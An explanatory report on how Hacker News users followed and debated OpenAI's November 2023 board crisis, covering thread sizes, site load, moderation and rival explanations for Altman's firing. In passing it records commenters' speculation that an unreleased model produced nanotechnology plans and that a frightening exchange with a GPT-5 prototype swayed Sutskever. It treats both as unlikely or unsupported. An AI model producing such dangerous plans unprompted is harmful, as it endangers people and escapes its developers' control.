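# Hacker News and the OpenAI board crisis, November 17 to 22, 2023

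## Hacker News, OpenAI's board and the five days of the crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors behind the firing were due to leave. In between, OpenAI went through two interim chief executives, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave. The board gave a few lines of explanation and then said almost nothing more, so outsiders had to work out what was happening from leaks, posts and press reports.

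Many of them did so on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and people who work in startups. Its users followed the crisis in a series of very large threads, where they argued mostly about why the board had fired Altman and who controlled OpenAI. The threads record what these outsiders, who were often well informed, believed before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

### How Hacker News works

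Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups, owns and runs Hacker News. Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, launched the site in 2007. Anyone with a free account can submit a link or a question, and other users can upvote it, which raises its score in points. A submission and its comments form a thread. The front page ranks submissions by points weighed against age, so a link that collects a few hundred points in its first hours can rank above one from the day before that has a thousand.

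Users cannot downvote a submission, but they can flag it as unsuitable, and enough flags push it down the page or hide it. Y Combinator also pays moderators, the best known being Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang". Moderators can change a title, merge duplicate threads, or move a thread up or down by hand.

On Hacker News, each reply appears indented under the comment it answers, and users vote on comments as well. A single comment can therefore start a long branch of replies, sometimes far from the thread's subject. Under a comment by the user mirzap about three researchers who had just left OpenAI, someone speculated about Microsoft's next move and called one option "less of a lift". More than a dozen comments followed on whether that phrase is decent English, including one in attempted Old English. In the thread on the resignation of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, users debated at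 length whether it is patronizing to open a reply with the other person's first name. The comment counts for these threads therefore include discussion that was not about OpenAI.

Hacker News users already knew Altman. Y Combinator had recruited him in 2014 to lead the firm, as Fortune (2023) recalled the day after the firing, and he stayed as its president until 2019. In *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*, soneca asked other users why the news had drawn so many votes. One of them, abetusk, called the site "the water cooler of the startup and Silicon Valley world" and guessed, without giving figures, that most of its heaviest contributors had some tie to Y Combinator. Another user, dzogchen, was less friendly and attributed the interest to Altman's standing as a religious leader of the site's "techbro cult". Some users thought the question was out of place and flagged it,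 although it had reached 129 points.

Hacker News users also discussed how Altman's time at Y Combinator had ended. Soon after the agreement on his return to OpenAI, a thread titled "Before OpenAI, Sam Altman was fired from Y Combinator by his mentor" drew more than 500 comments.

### OpenAI's structure and its directors

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. Its founders had set up the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in December 2015. OpenAI added the subsidiary later because training large AI models costs far more than donors were likely to give. Employees, Microsoft and other investors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, but their returns were capped. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft had a minority stake.

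The nonprofit was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure, and its directors ("the board" from here on) could hire and fire the chief executive of the whole enterprise. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work that people do) benefits all of humanity. One user explained in the Hacker News thread on the firing that everyone who invested in the subsidiary had to sign an operating agreement that put this mission ahead of profit.

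The nonprofit also had no shareholders, who in an ordinary company can vote the directors out. When mirzap predicted that somebody would fire OpenAI's board, a user called chasd00 asked who fires the board of a charity. On paper, only the directors themselves could do that.

Few people outside the company could have named those directors. Tsai (2023), a software developer whose blog gathered reactions to the firing, quoted one John Loeber on the question that had all of technology Twitter buzzing that day: who was on the board? There were six of them:

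- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The last four removed Altman. OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes would not have been a majority at the start of the year, when the board had nine members. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd then resigned. OpenAI had not filled their seats by November, so Sutskever and the three outside directors had four of the six votes, just enough for a majority.

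Two movements came up constantly in arguments about these people. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and part of the movement gives priority to the risks of advanced AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. One user in the firing thread summarized e/acc as "gotta go fast". The Wall Street Journal also linked EA to the board. *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, quotes the newspaper on how EA had hung over the board's politics for months.

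### From the firing to the agreement

OpenAI and most of the people involved were on Pacific time. Much of the press used Eastern time, which is three hours ahead, so some events have two dates.

On Thursday evening, November 16, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call at noon Pacific (3 pm Eastern) on Friday, the whole board was there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman got a text at 12:19 pm and learned on a call a few minutes later that he would lose his board seat but keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time, while the American stock markets were still open. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and named as interim chief executive the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who had known since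 the night before.

This timetable comes from Brockman, who was not a neutral source, but the board never published another. The board had announced that he would step down as chair but stay at the company. That evening, a few hours after the announcement, he posted that "based on today's news, I quit", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Three senior researchers left after him the same night. They were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Their names meant little to most newspaper readers, but on Hacker News the user suziemanul told others to look up Pachocki's and Mądry's publication records, and called their departure a loss from which it would be hard to recover. The three departures were the first sign that the board might have trouble keeping the people who built the models.

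By Saturday, November 18, the press was reporting that the board was discussing Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but then did not. A Bloomberg article that a user pasted into the resignations thread describes the situation at about 12:15 p.m. Pacific on Sunday. Altman and Brockman were in OpenAI's offices. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was pressing it to step down and reinstate Altman, as were the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was leading the talks between the sides, which had stalled over who would sit on the board afterwards.

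Meanwhile, the board was looking for another chief executive. It reportedly sounded out Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, but both declined. It also approached Dario Amodei, who ran the rival company Anthropic, about a possible merger, without success. On Sunday night it chose Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as Robison (2023) reported in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*. Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be coming back, according to DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft*.

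Within hours, at 11:53 pm Pacific on Sunday (2:53 am Eastern on Monday), Nadella (2023) responded with a post saying that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In the same post, he said he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

On Monday, November 20, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Signatures were added so quickly that Hacker News had competing threads with different totals. *Hacker News Top Stories with Summaries* (HackerNews Digest Daily, 2023) listed two for that day, one linking to a WIRED story with nearly 500 signatures and the other to a post by the journalist Kara Swisher with 550. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).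 Other accounts put the total at 745.

Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired, also signed the letter. On Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority, so the letter could make their position difficult but could not remove them.

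They held out through Monday, while the company described "intense discussions" to reunite OpenAI in a memo. The crisis ended late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time (Wednesday, November 22, in the East), when OpenAI posted that it had an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, copied out the post that day.

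Only one of the four board members who had removed Altman kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board, and Altman accepted an internal investigation of his conduct. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement at the end of November.

The table matches each event with its main thread. The firing thread's totals come from Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of OpenAI pages that did well on the site. Figures marked "early" date from about the time a thread entered Hacker News's list of best stories and are far below the final numbers. The firing thread, for example, had 1,341 points and 422 comments at that stage. A dash means no figure or title is available. Swisher's count of signatures had a separate thread, "550 of 700 Employees OpenAI tell the board to resign", with 583 points and a single comment, most likely because moderators had moved the discussion elsewhere.

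| Date and time (Pacific) | Event | Main thread | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri., Nov. 17, soon after noon | The board fires Altman | "OpenAI's board has fired Sam Altman" | 5,710 | 2,530 |
| Fri., Nov. 17, evening | Brockman resigns | "Greg Brockman quits OpenAI" | 537 (early) | 274 (early) |
| Fri., Nov. 17, night | Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor resign | Thread headed by mirzap's comment | – | – |
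| Sat., Nov. 18, to Sun., Nov. 19 | Talks on Altman's return | "OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO" | 727 (early) | 992 (early) |
| Sun., Nov. 19, night | The board appoints Shear | – | – | – |
| Sun., Nov. 19, 11:53 pm (Mon., 2:53 am Eastern) | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman | "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others to join Microsoft" | 677 (early) | 527 (early) |
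| Mon., Nov. 20 | Employees publish the staff letter | "OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns" | – | – |
| Mon., Nov. 20 | Sutskever states his regret | "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" | 595 (early) | 400 (early) |
| Tue., Nov. 21, late evening (Wed., Nov. 22, Eastern) | OpenAI announces the agreement | "We have reached an agreement in principle for Sam to return …" | 674 (early) | 603 (early), later over 1,800 |

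## Traffic, votes and moderation

The thread on Altman's firing drew so many readers that Hacker News struggled to serve it. In a notice at the top, a moderator wrote that the site's "poor single-core server process has smoke coming out its ears". The moderator first asked users to log out, which would speed up the site for them and reduce the load on the server, but warned them to make sure they could log back in. An edit later changed the advice to opening the site in a private browser window, so people wouldn't have to log in again. The moderator had also split the thread into smaller pages, so readers had to click "More" at the bottom of each page or follow links in the notice to see all of it.

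### The single core and its replacement

The program behind Hacker News ran on a single processor core, which handles one stream of instructions at a time, so requests had to queue when thousands of people opened a long thread at once.

Logging out helped because the site sent logged-out readers stored copies of pages through a separate program, the web server Nginx. A moderator had described this setup some years earlier. The main program has to build each logged-in user's page individually, because the page shows their username and marks the comments they have already voted on. Readers who switched to a private window mostly stopped using the overloaded core.

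The shortcut did not always make pages load faster. In a 2023 discussion, lkbm timed the site at 106 milliseconds when logged in and 350 in a private window, and guessed that the server was checking anonymous visitors for bots. These timings measured only one reader's wait, not the total work on the core that worried the moderators.

The measures may not have been enough on the first evening. At 6:28 pm, a user called sammyo wrote that Hacker News "just went down" in a discussion of the firing on MetaFilter, a community weblog, titled *A torrid love affair with GPT-5 has not been ruled out* (Rhaomi, 2023). This is one person's report, without details of how long the outage lasted or how many people it affected.

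Moderators split the thread on Altman's return too, and its top comment was a short note with links to the full discussion. Splitting threads kept the site running but hid most of the discussion from anyone who read only the first page. One automatic summary of the firing thread counted 288 comments, probably because it covered only the first page, when the final total was about 2,530.

The permanent repair was already under way, and it took another ten months. Hacker News is written in Arc, a language Paul Graham designed, and Arc ran on top of another language, Racket. Lisp Journey's *Hacker News now runs on top of Common Lisp* collects Daniel Gackle's (dang's) statements about replacing Racket. In 2019 he described rebuilding Arc in layers, each written in the one below, so that only the lowest layer would need rewriting for a new system. One of the new versions, Clarc, translated Arc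 into Common Lisp, an older and faster language in the same family. By 2022 he had reported that Clarc was much faster, would let the site use several cores and was almost done, but that he rarely found time to work on it.

Clarc went into service around the start of September 2024, running on SBCL, a free compiler for Common Lisp, and almost nobody noticed. On September 5, philipkglass saw a thread of more than 700 comments on a single page and emailed to ask whether the site had stopped splitting long threads across pages. Gackle replied that the splitting was "turned off for now" because the performance work had finally gone live. He had tried an apparently simpler fix, a newer version of Racket that was supposed to be faster, but the site "slowed to a crawl".

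In February 2026 philipkglass wrote that even the largest discussions no longer needed splitting and that the server froze or restarted much less often, although traffic had kept growing. But in the same discussion a moderator mentioned a major slowdown the night before, which had ended when SBCL ran out of memory. One user suspected that the site's recent switch to a new method of freeing memory was to blame.

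### How large the firing thread was

When the user soneca asked why the firing was such a big deal, the thread about it was already the third most upvoted submission in the history of Hacker News. The 2011 thread on the death of Steve Jobs was fourth. The firing thread finished with 5,710 points. In the spring of 2026 it still had the highest score of any OpenAI page in Plushcap's tally, ahead of the launches of GPT-4 (4,091 points), the video generator Sora (3,647) and GPT-4o (3,138). The August 2025 launch of GPT-5 got 2,063.

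According to Plushcap, the firing thread had 40 percent more points than the GPT-4 thread but only 23 more comments (2,530 against 2,507).

Several users objected to the comparison with Jobs because Hacker News had far fewer users in 2011. One of them, crazygringo, tried to correct for this. Another user had tracked the average score of front-page stories over the years. In the week Jobs died it was 62.68 points, and in the week of the firing it was 145.54. Dividing the second number by the first gives a factor of about 2.32, which crazygringo applied to the 4,338 points of the Jobs thread:

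4,338 × (145.54 ÷ 62.68) ≈ 10,073

The firing thread had 5,341 points at that moment, a little over half as many. With its final score it reaches about 57 percent.

The calculation assumes that if the average story gets 2.32 times as many votes as before, a story that everybody cares about would too. This may not be true. An ordinary story gets votes from a small share of the people on the site, and its score depends on how freely they vote and how many other stories compete for their attention. A story like the death of Jobs may get a vote from a large share of everyone who sees it. For such a story, growth in the number of active users would be a better guide, and that could have been faster or slower than growth in the average score. If the two weekly averages include the giant threads, the true factor would also be somewhat higher than 2.32, because the Jobs thread would have raised the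 low 2011 average proportionally more.

The ranking is more certain than the exact figure. The Jobs thread ranks above the firing thread, using the latter's final score, if votes inflated by more than 32 percent in those twelve years. Another user, skinnymuch, pointed out that the number of internet users had grown from about 2 billion to 5 billion worldwide and from about 220 million to over 310 million in the United States. Even if votes inflated only as much as the number of American users grew, about 41 percent, the Jobs thread would be ahead.

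soneca accepted that votes had inflated but did not think it settled the question, and was more curious about why the firing had beaten nearly everything else. Inflation is little help there. It cannot explain why the firing got so many more votes than GPT-4 had in March of the same year.

### Users' explanations for the attention

DavidSJ, whose answer soneca marked as accepted, wrote that the firing came from nowhere during an astonishingly good year for OpenAI. The board also announced it in much harsher language than companies usually use when they part with a chief executive, and did so during market hours, blindsiding investors and partners. DavidSJ added that the firing had exposed a split inside OpenAI over a technology that many people expected to matter as much as agriculture or industry.

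A user called 542458 responded to the comparison with Jobs by arguing that if Apple had suddenly fired him at the height of its revival and publicly accused him of lying, that would have been bigger news than his death. Another user, zeitgeistcowboy, pointed out that people had known Jobs was ill.

Many startups had built products on OpenAI's models, and the Hacker News user kolinko worried that the company might now block access to the models or change direction. Another user, dvfjsdhgfv, thought everyone shared this fear and expected competitors such as Claude to benefit. People who had built GPTs, OpenAI's name for custom versions of ChatGPT, wanted to know whether the promised GPT store would still open.

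Some answers were about Hacker News itself. smokel pointed to Altman's Y Combinator past, and iambateman said Altman's influence on the site was the biggest reason for the thread's rank. civilitty attributed it to a love of drama, now that Elon Musk had become predictable. photochemsyn doubted that the firing mattered much outside a corporate world that worships chief executives, and thought OpenAI releasing its code and models would be a much bigger deal.

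The scores of other threads allow a rough check on these explanations. Dependence on OpenAI's products was real, but the thread on the November 8 outage of ChatGPT and the developer service, nine days before the firing, got 537 points. Interest in the technology could bring in thousands of votes, as GPT-4 had shown. Altman's fame at Y Combinator cannot have been enough alone, because OpenAI's own November 30 post confirming his return got only 708 points. By then, the news was more than a week old. Surprise best fits the difference between that score and the score for the announcement of his firing, though his fame probably made the surprise greater.

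### Y Combinator's influence

Altman had helped shape the rules of Hacker News. In *New Hacker News Guideline*, a post on Y Combinator's blog, he announced a rule against gratuitous negativity in comments and asked users to enforce it with gentle reminders. He was also excited about a coming feature, code-named "Modnesty", that would give users more of the moderators' power. In *Two HN Announcements*, he presented it as an experiment that the site would withdraw if it turned out badly.

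Altman had left Y Combinator four years before the firing, but the firm's founders remained on his side. One commenter noted during the crisis that Graham had recently praised Altman in public, and that Jessica Livingston, another Y Combinator founder and an early OpenAI donor, had shared the praise and hoped the board would bring him back. Readers could reasonably wonder whether the story would get neutral treatment on their site.

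The moderators' standing answer to such suspicions predates the crisis. "We moderate HN less, not more, when YC or YC startups are the story," dang wrote, calling this the site's first rule of moderation. The rule has exceptions. Moderators normally push down repetitive complaints about companies, and dang acknowledged that they had recently begun to do this more to complaints about startups funded by Y Combinator, though still less than to complaints about others. In the summer of 2023 a user asked why moderators had lowered the ranking of stories about Reddit, an early Y Combinator investment. A moderator replied that the site had carried more than 500 threads about Reddit in three weeks, that any other topic so repetitive would have been penalized much sooner, and that moderators do not announce such changes.

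Moderators sometimes also have to override the software in order to moderate a story less. In 2026 a story involving Y Combinator missed the front page because it had set off the software that detects voting rings, which are groups of people who upvote a story together. dang reported that the moderators had merged the duplicate threads and removed the automatic penalty so that the story would be on the front page. One submitter suspected that the software had mistaken innocent resubmissions for a ring. dang answered that only 10 percent of the votes had come from resubmissions.

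Critics have not always believed these assurances. olalonde submitted an article titled *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*, which alleged that Hacker News seemed to have manually lowered a popular post critical of the firm. dang again cited the rule. Outsiders cannot check such claims because the site's code is secret. Lisp Journey quotes dang as saying that much of the code consists of defenses against abuse that would stop working if people knew about them.

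The rule may not have covered the OpenAI story, since OpenAI had not gone through Y Combinator's startup program. The activity visible to users in November 2023 does not suggest that moderators were protecting Altman. The thread on how he had lost his job at Y Combinator stayed up. The user crazygringo was annoyed that soneca's question was flagged, and wanted users to be able to rescue flagged submissions by vouching for them, as they can with comments. But the question posed little threat to Altman or Y Combinator, and some users may have flagged it because they were tired of the subject.

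### Votes and opinions

An upvote on a submission shows only that a user wanted others to see it. Users who thought the board reckless and users who thought it brave could upvote the same link, so the 5,710 points do not show how many held each view. Comments carry more information, even though the thread strayed to topics such as whether Marx was a utopian. But commenters are a self-selected minority of readers, and a few of them can write a great deal.

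Counting the commenters on each side would require reading and sorting the comments, then deciding how to count people who posted repeatedly or changed their minds. Users relied on impressions instead. In soneca's thread, wood_spirit wrote that the median commenter seemed to think OpenAI had committed "commercial suicide" and that Altman would start the competitor to displace it. wood_spirit disagreed, expecting that investors would avoid Altman and that he would be mostly forgotten by the next hype cycle.

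MetaFilter users disagreed about whether the Hacker News comments were worth reading. On the evening of the firing, a user in Rhaomi's MetaFilter discussion told everyone to stay away from the Hacker News thread. By the next morning another user, polymodus, had read it anyway and found many poor comments but some good ones, including one that accused Altman of trying to sell out to the Borg, an old nickname for Microsoft.

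## Dishonesty, safety and effective altruism as explanations of the firing

The board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but did not say what he had hidden or misstated. Some Hacker News users took the phrase as an accusation of lying. Others thought the board was using it to cover up a quarrel about AI safety. As details about the directors spread, many came to blame effective altruism for the firing.

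### What "not consistently candid" meant

Users who believed the board's accusation of dishonesty argued that boards rarely speak this way about a chief executive. In the thread on Brockman's resignation, one of them recalled that Travis Kalanick formally resigned from Uber in 2017 and stayed on its board until 2019. The same user thought no board would fire a chief executive and "call him a liar if you have any choice about it", and guessed that Altman had done something possibly criminal on OpenAI's behalf, which the directors had to disown at once. Because Brockman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were defending Altman, the user thought his conduct was probably in a legal grey area and related to training better models. In the replies, a user suggested that an unreleased model had drawn up plans for nanotechnology, but considered this unlikely.

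Self-dealing was a more ordinary guess. One user distinguished between a private interest that an executive persuades the board to accept and one that he conceals from it. Concealment would explain the board's wording, and at a nonprofit it might also break the rules for charities. A user in the same thread objected that it made little sense to take the chairmanship from Brockman unless he was involved too.

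Another user conceded that there might be "a scandal to be found" but expected the real reason to be something else. Suspicions about Microsoft were even vaguer. One user in the firing thread blamed Nadella's surprise appearance at OpenAI's first developer conference eleven days earlier. A user in the Brockman thread imagined donors who disliked Microsoft's "sweetheart deals" and would welcome the firing. Neither named a deal that Altman had kept from the directors.

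Much of the Brockman thread was about whether a company would risk accusing Altman of dishonesty if he had not lied. The user anigbrowl told another user, johnwheeler, that a firing is not like a breakup between friends, where someone adds a mean remark to make clear that it is over. Company lawyers, anigbrowl argued, prefer platitudes because damaging a person's reputation can be expensive. Another user pointed out that Altman had led a company "from $0 to $90 billion", so his lost earnings could be enormous. On this view, either Altman had lied or OpenAI's lawyers had failed to do their job. One user suggested a third possibility, that somebody at OpenAI hated Altman and had dismissed the lawyers' advice.

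The legal risk was too small to support this argument. Several users pointed out that defamation cases are hard for public figures to win in the United States. Altman would have had to prove that the directors knew their statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was, not that they meant to hurt him, as these users thought. Directors who honestly believed that he had misled them were fairly safe. In Britain the defendant has to prove that the statement is true, as one user correctly told another who thought the burden of proof was on the person suing there too.

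The argument also assumed that the board was careful, and early signs suggested otherwise. The directors had published the news before the stock markets closed, which one user could explain only as "a huge timing mistake or a massive feeling of urgency". They had also announced that Brockman would stay, hours before he quit. When one user called the board smart and savvy, another replied that these words hardly fit directors who did not know what their own chairman thought. If they could misjudge Brockman so badly, they could also have chosen their words about Altman without much legal advice, in which case the harshness of the announcement is weak evidence of how serious his conduct was.

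One user in the firing thread thought the press release made the reason obvious, since half of the text repeated that OpenAI was a nonprofit meant to help all of humanity. Another answered that a general disagreement about direction would not have led to such an abrupt firing or an accusation of lying. On Sunday night the directors repeated the accusation in a memo to staff, blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", but still gave no example.

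### A split over safety

According to the safety explanation, Sutskever wanted to develop AI cautiously, Altman wanted to sell it quickly, and the outside directors sided with Sutskever. The press encouraged this view from the start. Fortune (2023) reported the day after the firing that anonymous sources said AI safety was central to the shake-up. In the Brockman thread, one user said the press release was a cover for a "deep seated philosophical disagreement" that had come to a head with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced on November 6.

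Some users thought such a firing would be justified. One complained in the firing thread that releasing custom GPTs was "a rush to deliver half-baked tech". This user had asked a GPT advertised as a "100x Engineer" to make a simple game and received only a skeleton of the code. The complaint was about quality and had little to do with the fear that AI might kill everyone. Another user disagreed with the new course, saying it would be as good for society as putting Greenpeace in charge of nuclear power.

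Users brought up the nuclear comparison again when they argued over whether fear of an AI catastrophe has any basis. One called both AI doom and the singularity (runaway AI progress) matters of taste. Another asked whether that put AI doom in the same class as nuclear war, which also had not happened but which many experts thought possible and terrible.

The user who gave the longest answer wrote that nuclear war had a simple mechanism made of proven parts. Both sides had working bombs and missiles, the First World War had shown how a political crisis can escalate, and the Second had shown what destroyed cities look like. The user saw "no mechanistic model" for AI and no expert proposing a specific path to extinction. A lone genius might build something horrible in a garage, but defenders would also have AI and could answer a "megaplague" with a quickly synthesized vaccine. The user admitted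 that these examples were fiction.

This shows that the evidence for the two dangers differs in kind, but the danger from AI could still be large, because people can have reason to worry about a technology before anyone can describe exactly how it would go wrong. The defensive half of the argument is weaker than the first half, since it relies on the same sort of imagined technology that the user had just objected to. Whoever was right, the danger from AI could explain the firing as long as the directors believed in it and acted on that belief.

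The appointment of Emmett Shear seemed to confirm that they had. On a podcast four months earlier, Shear had spoken of "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone", meaning everywhere the effects of an AI catastrophe could ever reach. 404 Media reported that he put the chance of an AI-induced apocalypse at between 5 and 50 percent. Gizmodo wrote that the board had "undoubtedly" chosen him because of these views. But the directors had first sounded out Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, neither of whom had a comparable reputation for warning about AI, so fear of an AI catastrophe cannot have been a condition for getting the job.

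Soon after his appointment, Shear himself wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He had an interest in calming the staff, most of whom were about to threaten to leave, but he was also one of the few people the directors had told anything. When Altman came back, Shear said he was "deeply pleased", according to Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*.

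Sutskever's change of sides was harder to explain if he had fired Altman to protect humanity. Three days after the firing, he signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and Fortune pointed out that by signing he was also threatening to quit. His statement of regret mentioned his love for "everything we've built". One possible explanation is that bringing Altman back had become the safer option, because by Monday the alternative was for Altman and most of the staff to continue the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would supervise them.

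Hacker News users tried to fit Sutskever's regret into their theories of the firing. In a thread on a New York Times report about the board's infighting, one user sorted the directors into a "team Speed" and a "team Safety" and found that the teams did not match the vote. The user thought Sutskever was the most likely to have switched sides, which "lines up with his regret and contrition", and suggested that a frightening exchange with a prototype of GPT-5 had prompted the switch. Another user thought the people who had moved against Altman had feared destroying their life's greatest work and had "panicked, and folded".

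On November 22, Reuters reported that several researchers had warned the directors before the firing about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The project was called Q*, pronounced "Q star". The report seemed to explain what Sutskever had seen, a question that Elon Musk continued to raise. In December, Fortune (2023) quoted Musk as saying that if Sutskever, a man with "a strong moral compass", had felt strongly enough to fire Altman, the world should know why. But Sutskever later said he had been considering Altman's removal for about a year, which fits badly with the idea that a secret breakthrough prompted the firing.

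### The case against effective altruism

Critics of effective altruism thought it had put people on the board who cared more about a hypothetical catastrophe than about OpenAI and did not know how to run a company. Two of the directors did have ties to the movement. DailyAI reported in *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) that Helen Toner had headed Effective Altruism Melbourne and that Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.

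The press disagreed about whether Adam D'Angelo had ties to effective altruism. The news site Semafor counted him as a third director with "deep ties" to the movement and described Sutskever as generally sympathetic to its views on AI. 404 Media named only Toner and McCauley. Nobody counted Altman or Brockman as effective altruists. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputed Semafor's article, which had concluded that the movement's followers were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

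Hacker News users focused their anger on Toner. She had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Altman reprimanded her for it, and executives discussed whether she should leave the board. After the firing, when those executives warned that the company might collapse, she answered that a collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". A user in the thread on the infighting concluded that she "simply wants OpenAI to die for humanity's sake".

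Several other critics said that destroying OpenAI would achieve nothing because somebody less careful would build the same technology. They compared it to the atomic bomb, which they said other countries would eventually have developed without Los Alamos. One user distrusted the cautious camp because safety could be a pretext for keeping AI in the hands of an elite, and said the world did not need "an AI priesthood that will inevitably turn corrupt".

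Toner's defenders quoted OpenAI's charter, under which the organization's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. One user wrote that Toner was "doing a better job of upholding the charter than Sam is". Another responded to the claim that others would build the technology anyway by arguing that OpenAI's commercial success was itself drawing in money and competitors, which sped up the race. If so, shutting OpenAI down could delay the technology even if others kept building it. The length of the delay would depend on OpenAI's lead, which users who raised the point put at about a year.

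The Times report suggested a different motive. The directors had argued for over a year, partly about who should fill the empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called it the first reporting that offered "a glimmer of an explanation". One Hacker News user calculated that if Toner left and Sutskever stayed loyal, Altman would have three of the five remaining votes and could fill the vacancies with allies, after which nobody could remove him. On this reasoning, the outside directors had to act first. But three of the six votes were not enough to expel Toner, so Altman would have needed either her resignation or a fourth vote.

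Some users thought Altman had reacted as any chief executive would if a director praised a competitor. Others replied that he worked for the board, and that telling a director to bring her concerns to him first reversed that relationship.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had discussed Toner in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read. One wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the newspaper took to mean more distance from effective altruism. The movement's best-known follower had been Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. So effective altruism played a part in the conflict, partly because Altman's side wanted to be rid of it. This does not show that it caused the firing, since Toner and McCauley could not have fired Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever.

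### The later record

The directors never gave safety as the explanation. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. She told The Wall Street Journal that the issue was a lack of trust. The blogger Zvi reported in *OpenAI*, a post on Altman's return, that Mira Murati had also said in an interview that safety had nothing to do with it. Both had reasons to play safety down by then, Toner because critics had cast her as a saboteur and Murati because she was speaking for the company. But the directors' memo of November 19 had given the same reason for the firing before the outcome was known.

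The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the firing for OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and business partners. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The review was not fully independent, because WilmerHale's client was OpenAI, which Altman was running again.

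In May 2024 Toner finally gave examples in a podcast interview, which Fortune (2024) called her first extensive remarks since the crisis. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes of "outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

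The fund most closely matches the guess about concealed self-dealing, but OpenAI has maintained that Altman had no financial interest in it, and owning it does not by itself show that he profited. Her last example is more revealing because it connects two theories that Hacker News users had treated as rivals. Directors who did not care how fast OpenAI released products could still find it intolerable that they could not believe what Altman told them about safety.

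Sutskever's 2025 testimony made the firing look less like a plan by the outside directors. He had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Zvi (2025), in *OpenAI*, a post on the testimony, described Sutskever and Murati as the main actors. Sutskever also said that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced, according to TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025).

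This supports the users who had doubted the board's competence and Semafor's complaint about inexperience, though Sutskever, who was not an effective altruist, had taken part in the rush himself. Zvi argued that Altman's side had used effective altruism as a scapegoat to bury his misdeeds. The deposition supports the claim about scapegoating better than the claim about misdeeds. It shows that the complaints started among Altman's own executives, but many of Sutskever's examples had come from Murati, so his memo does not independently confirm what she reported.

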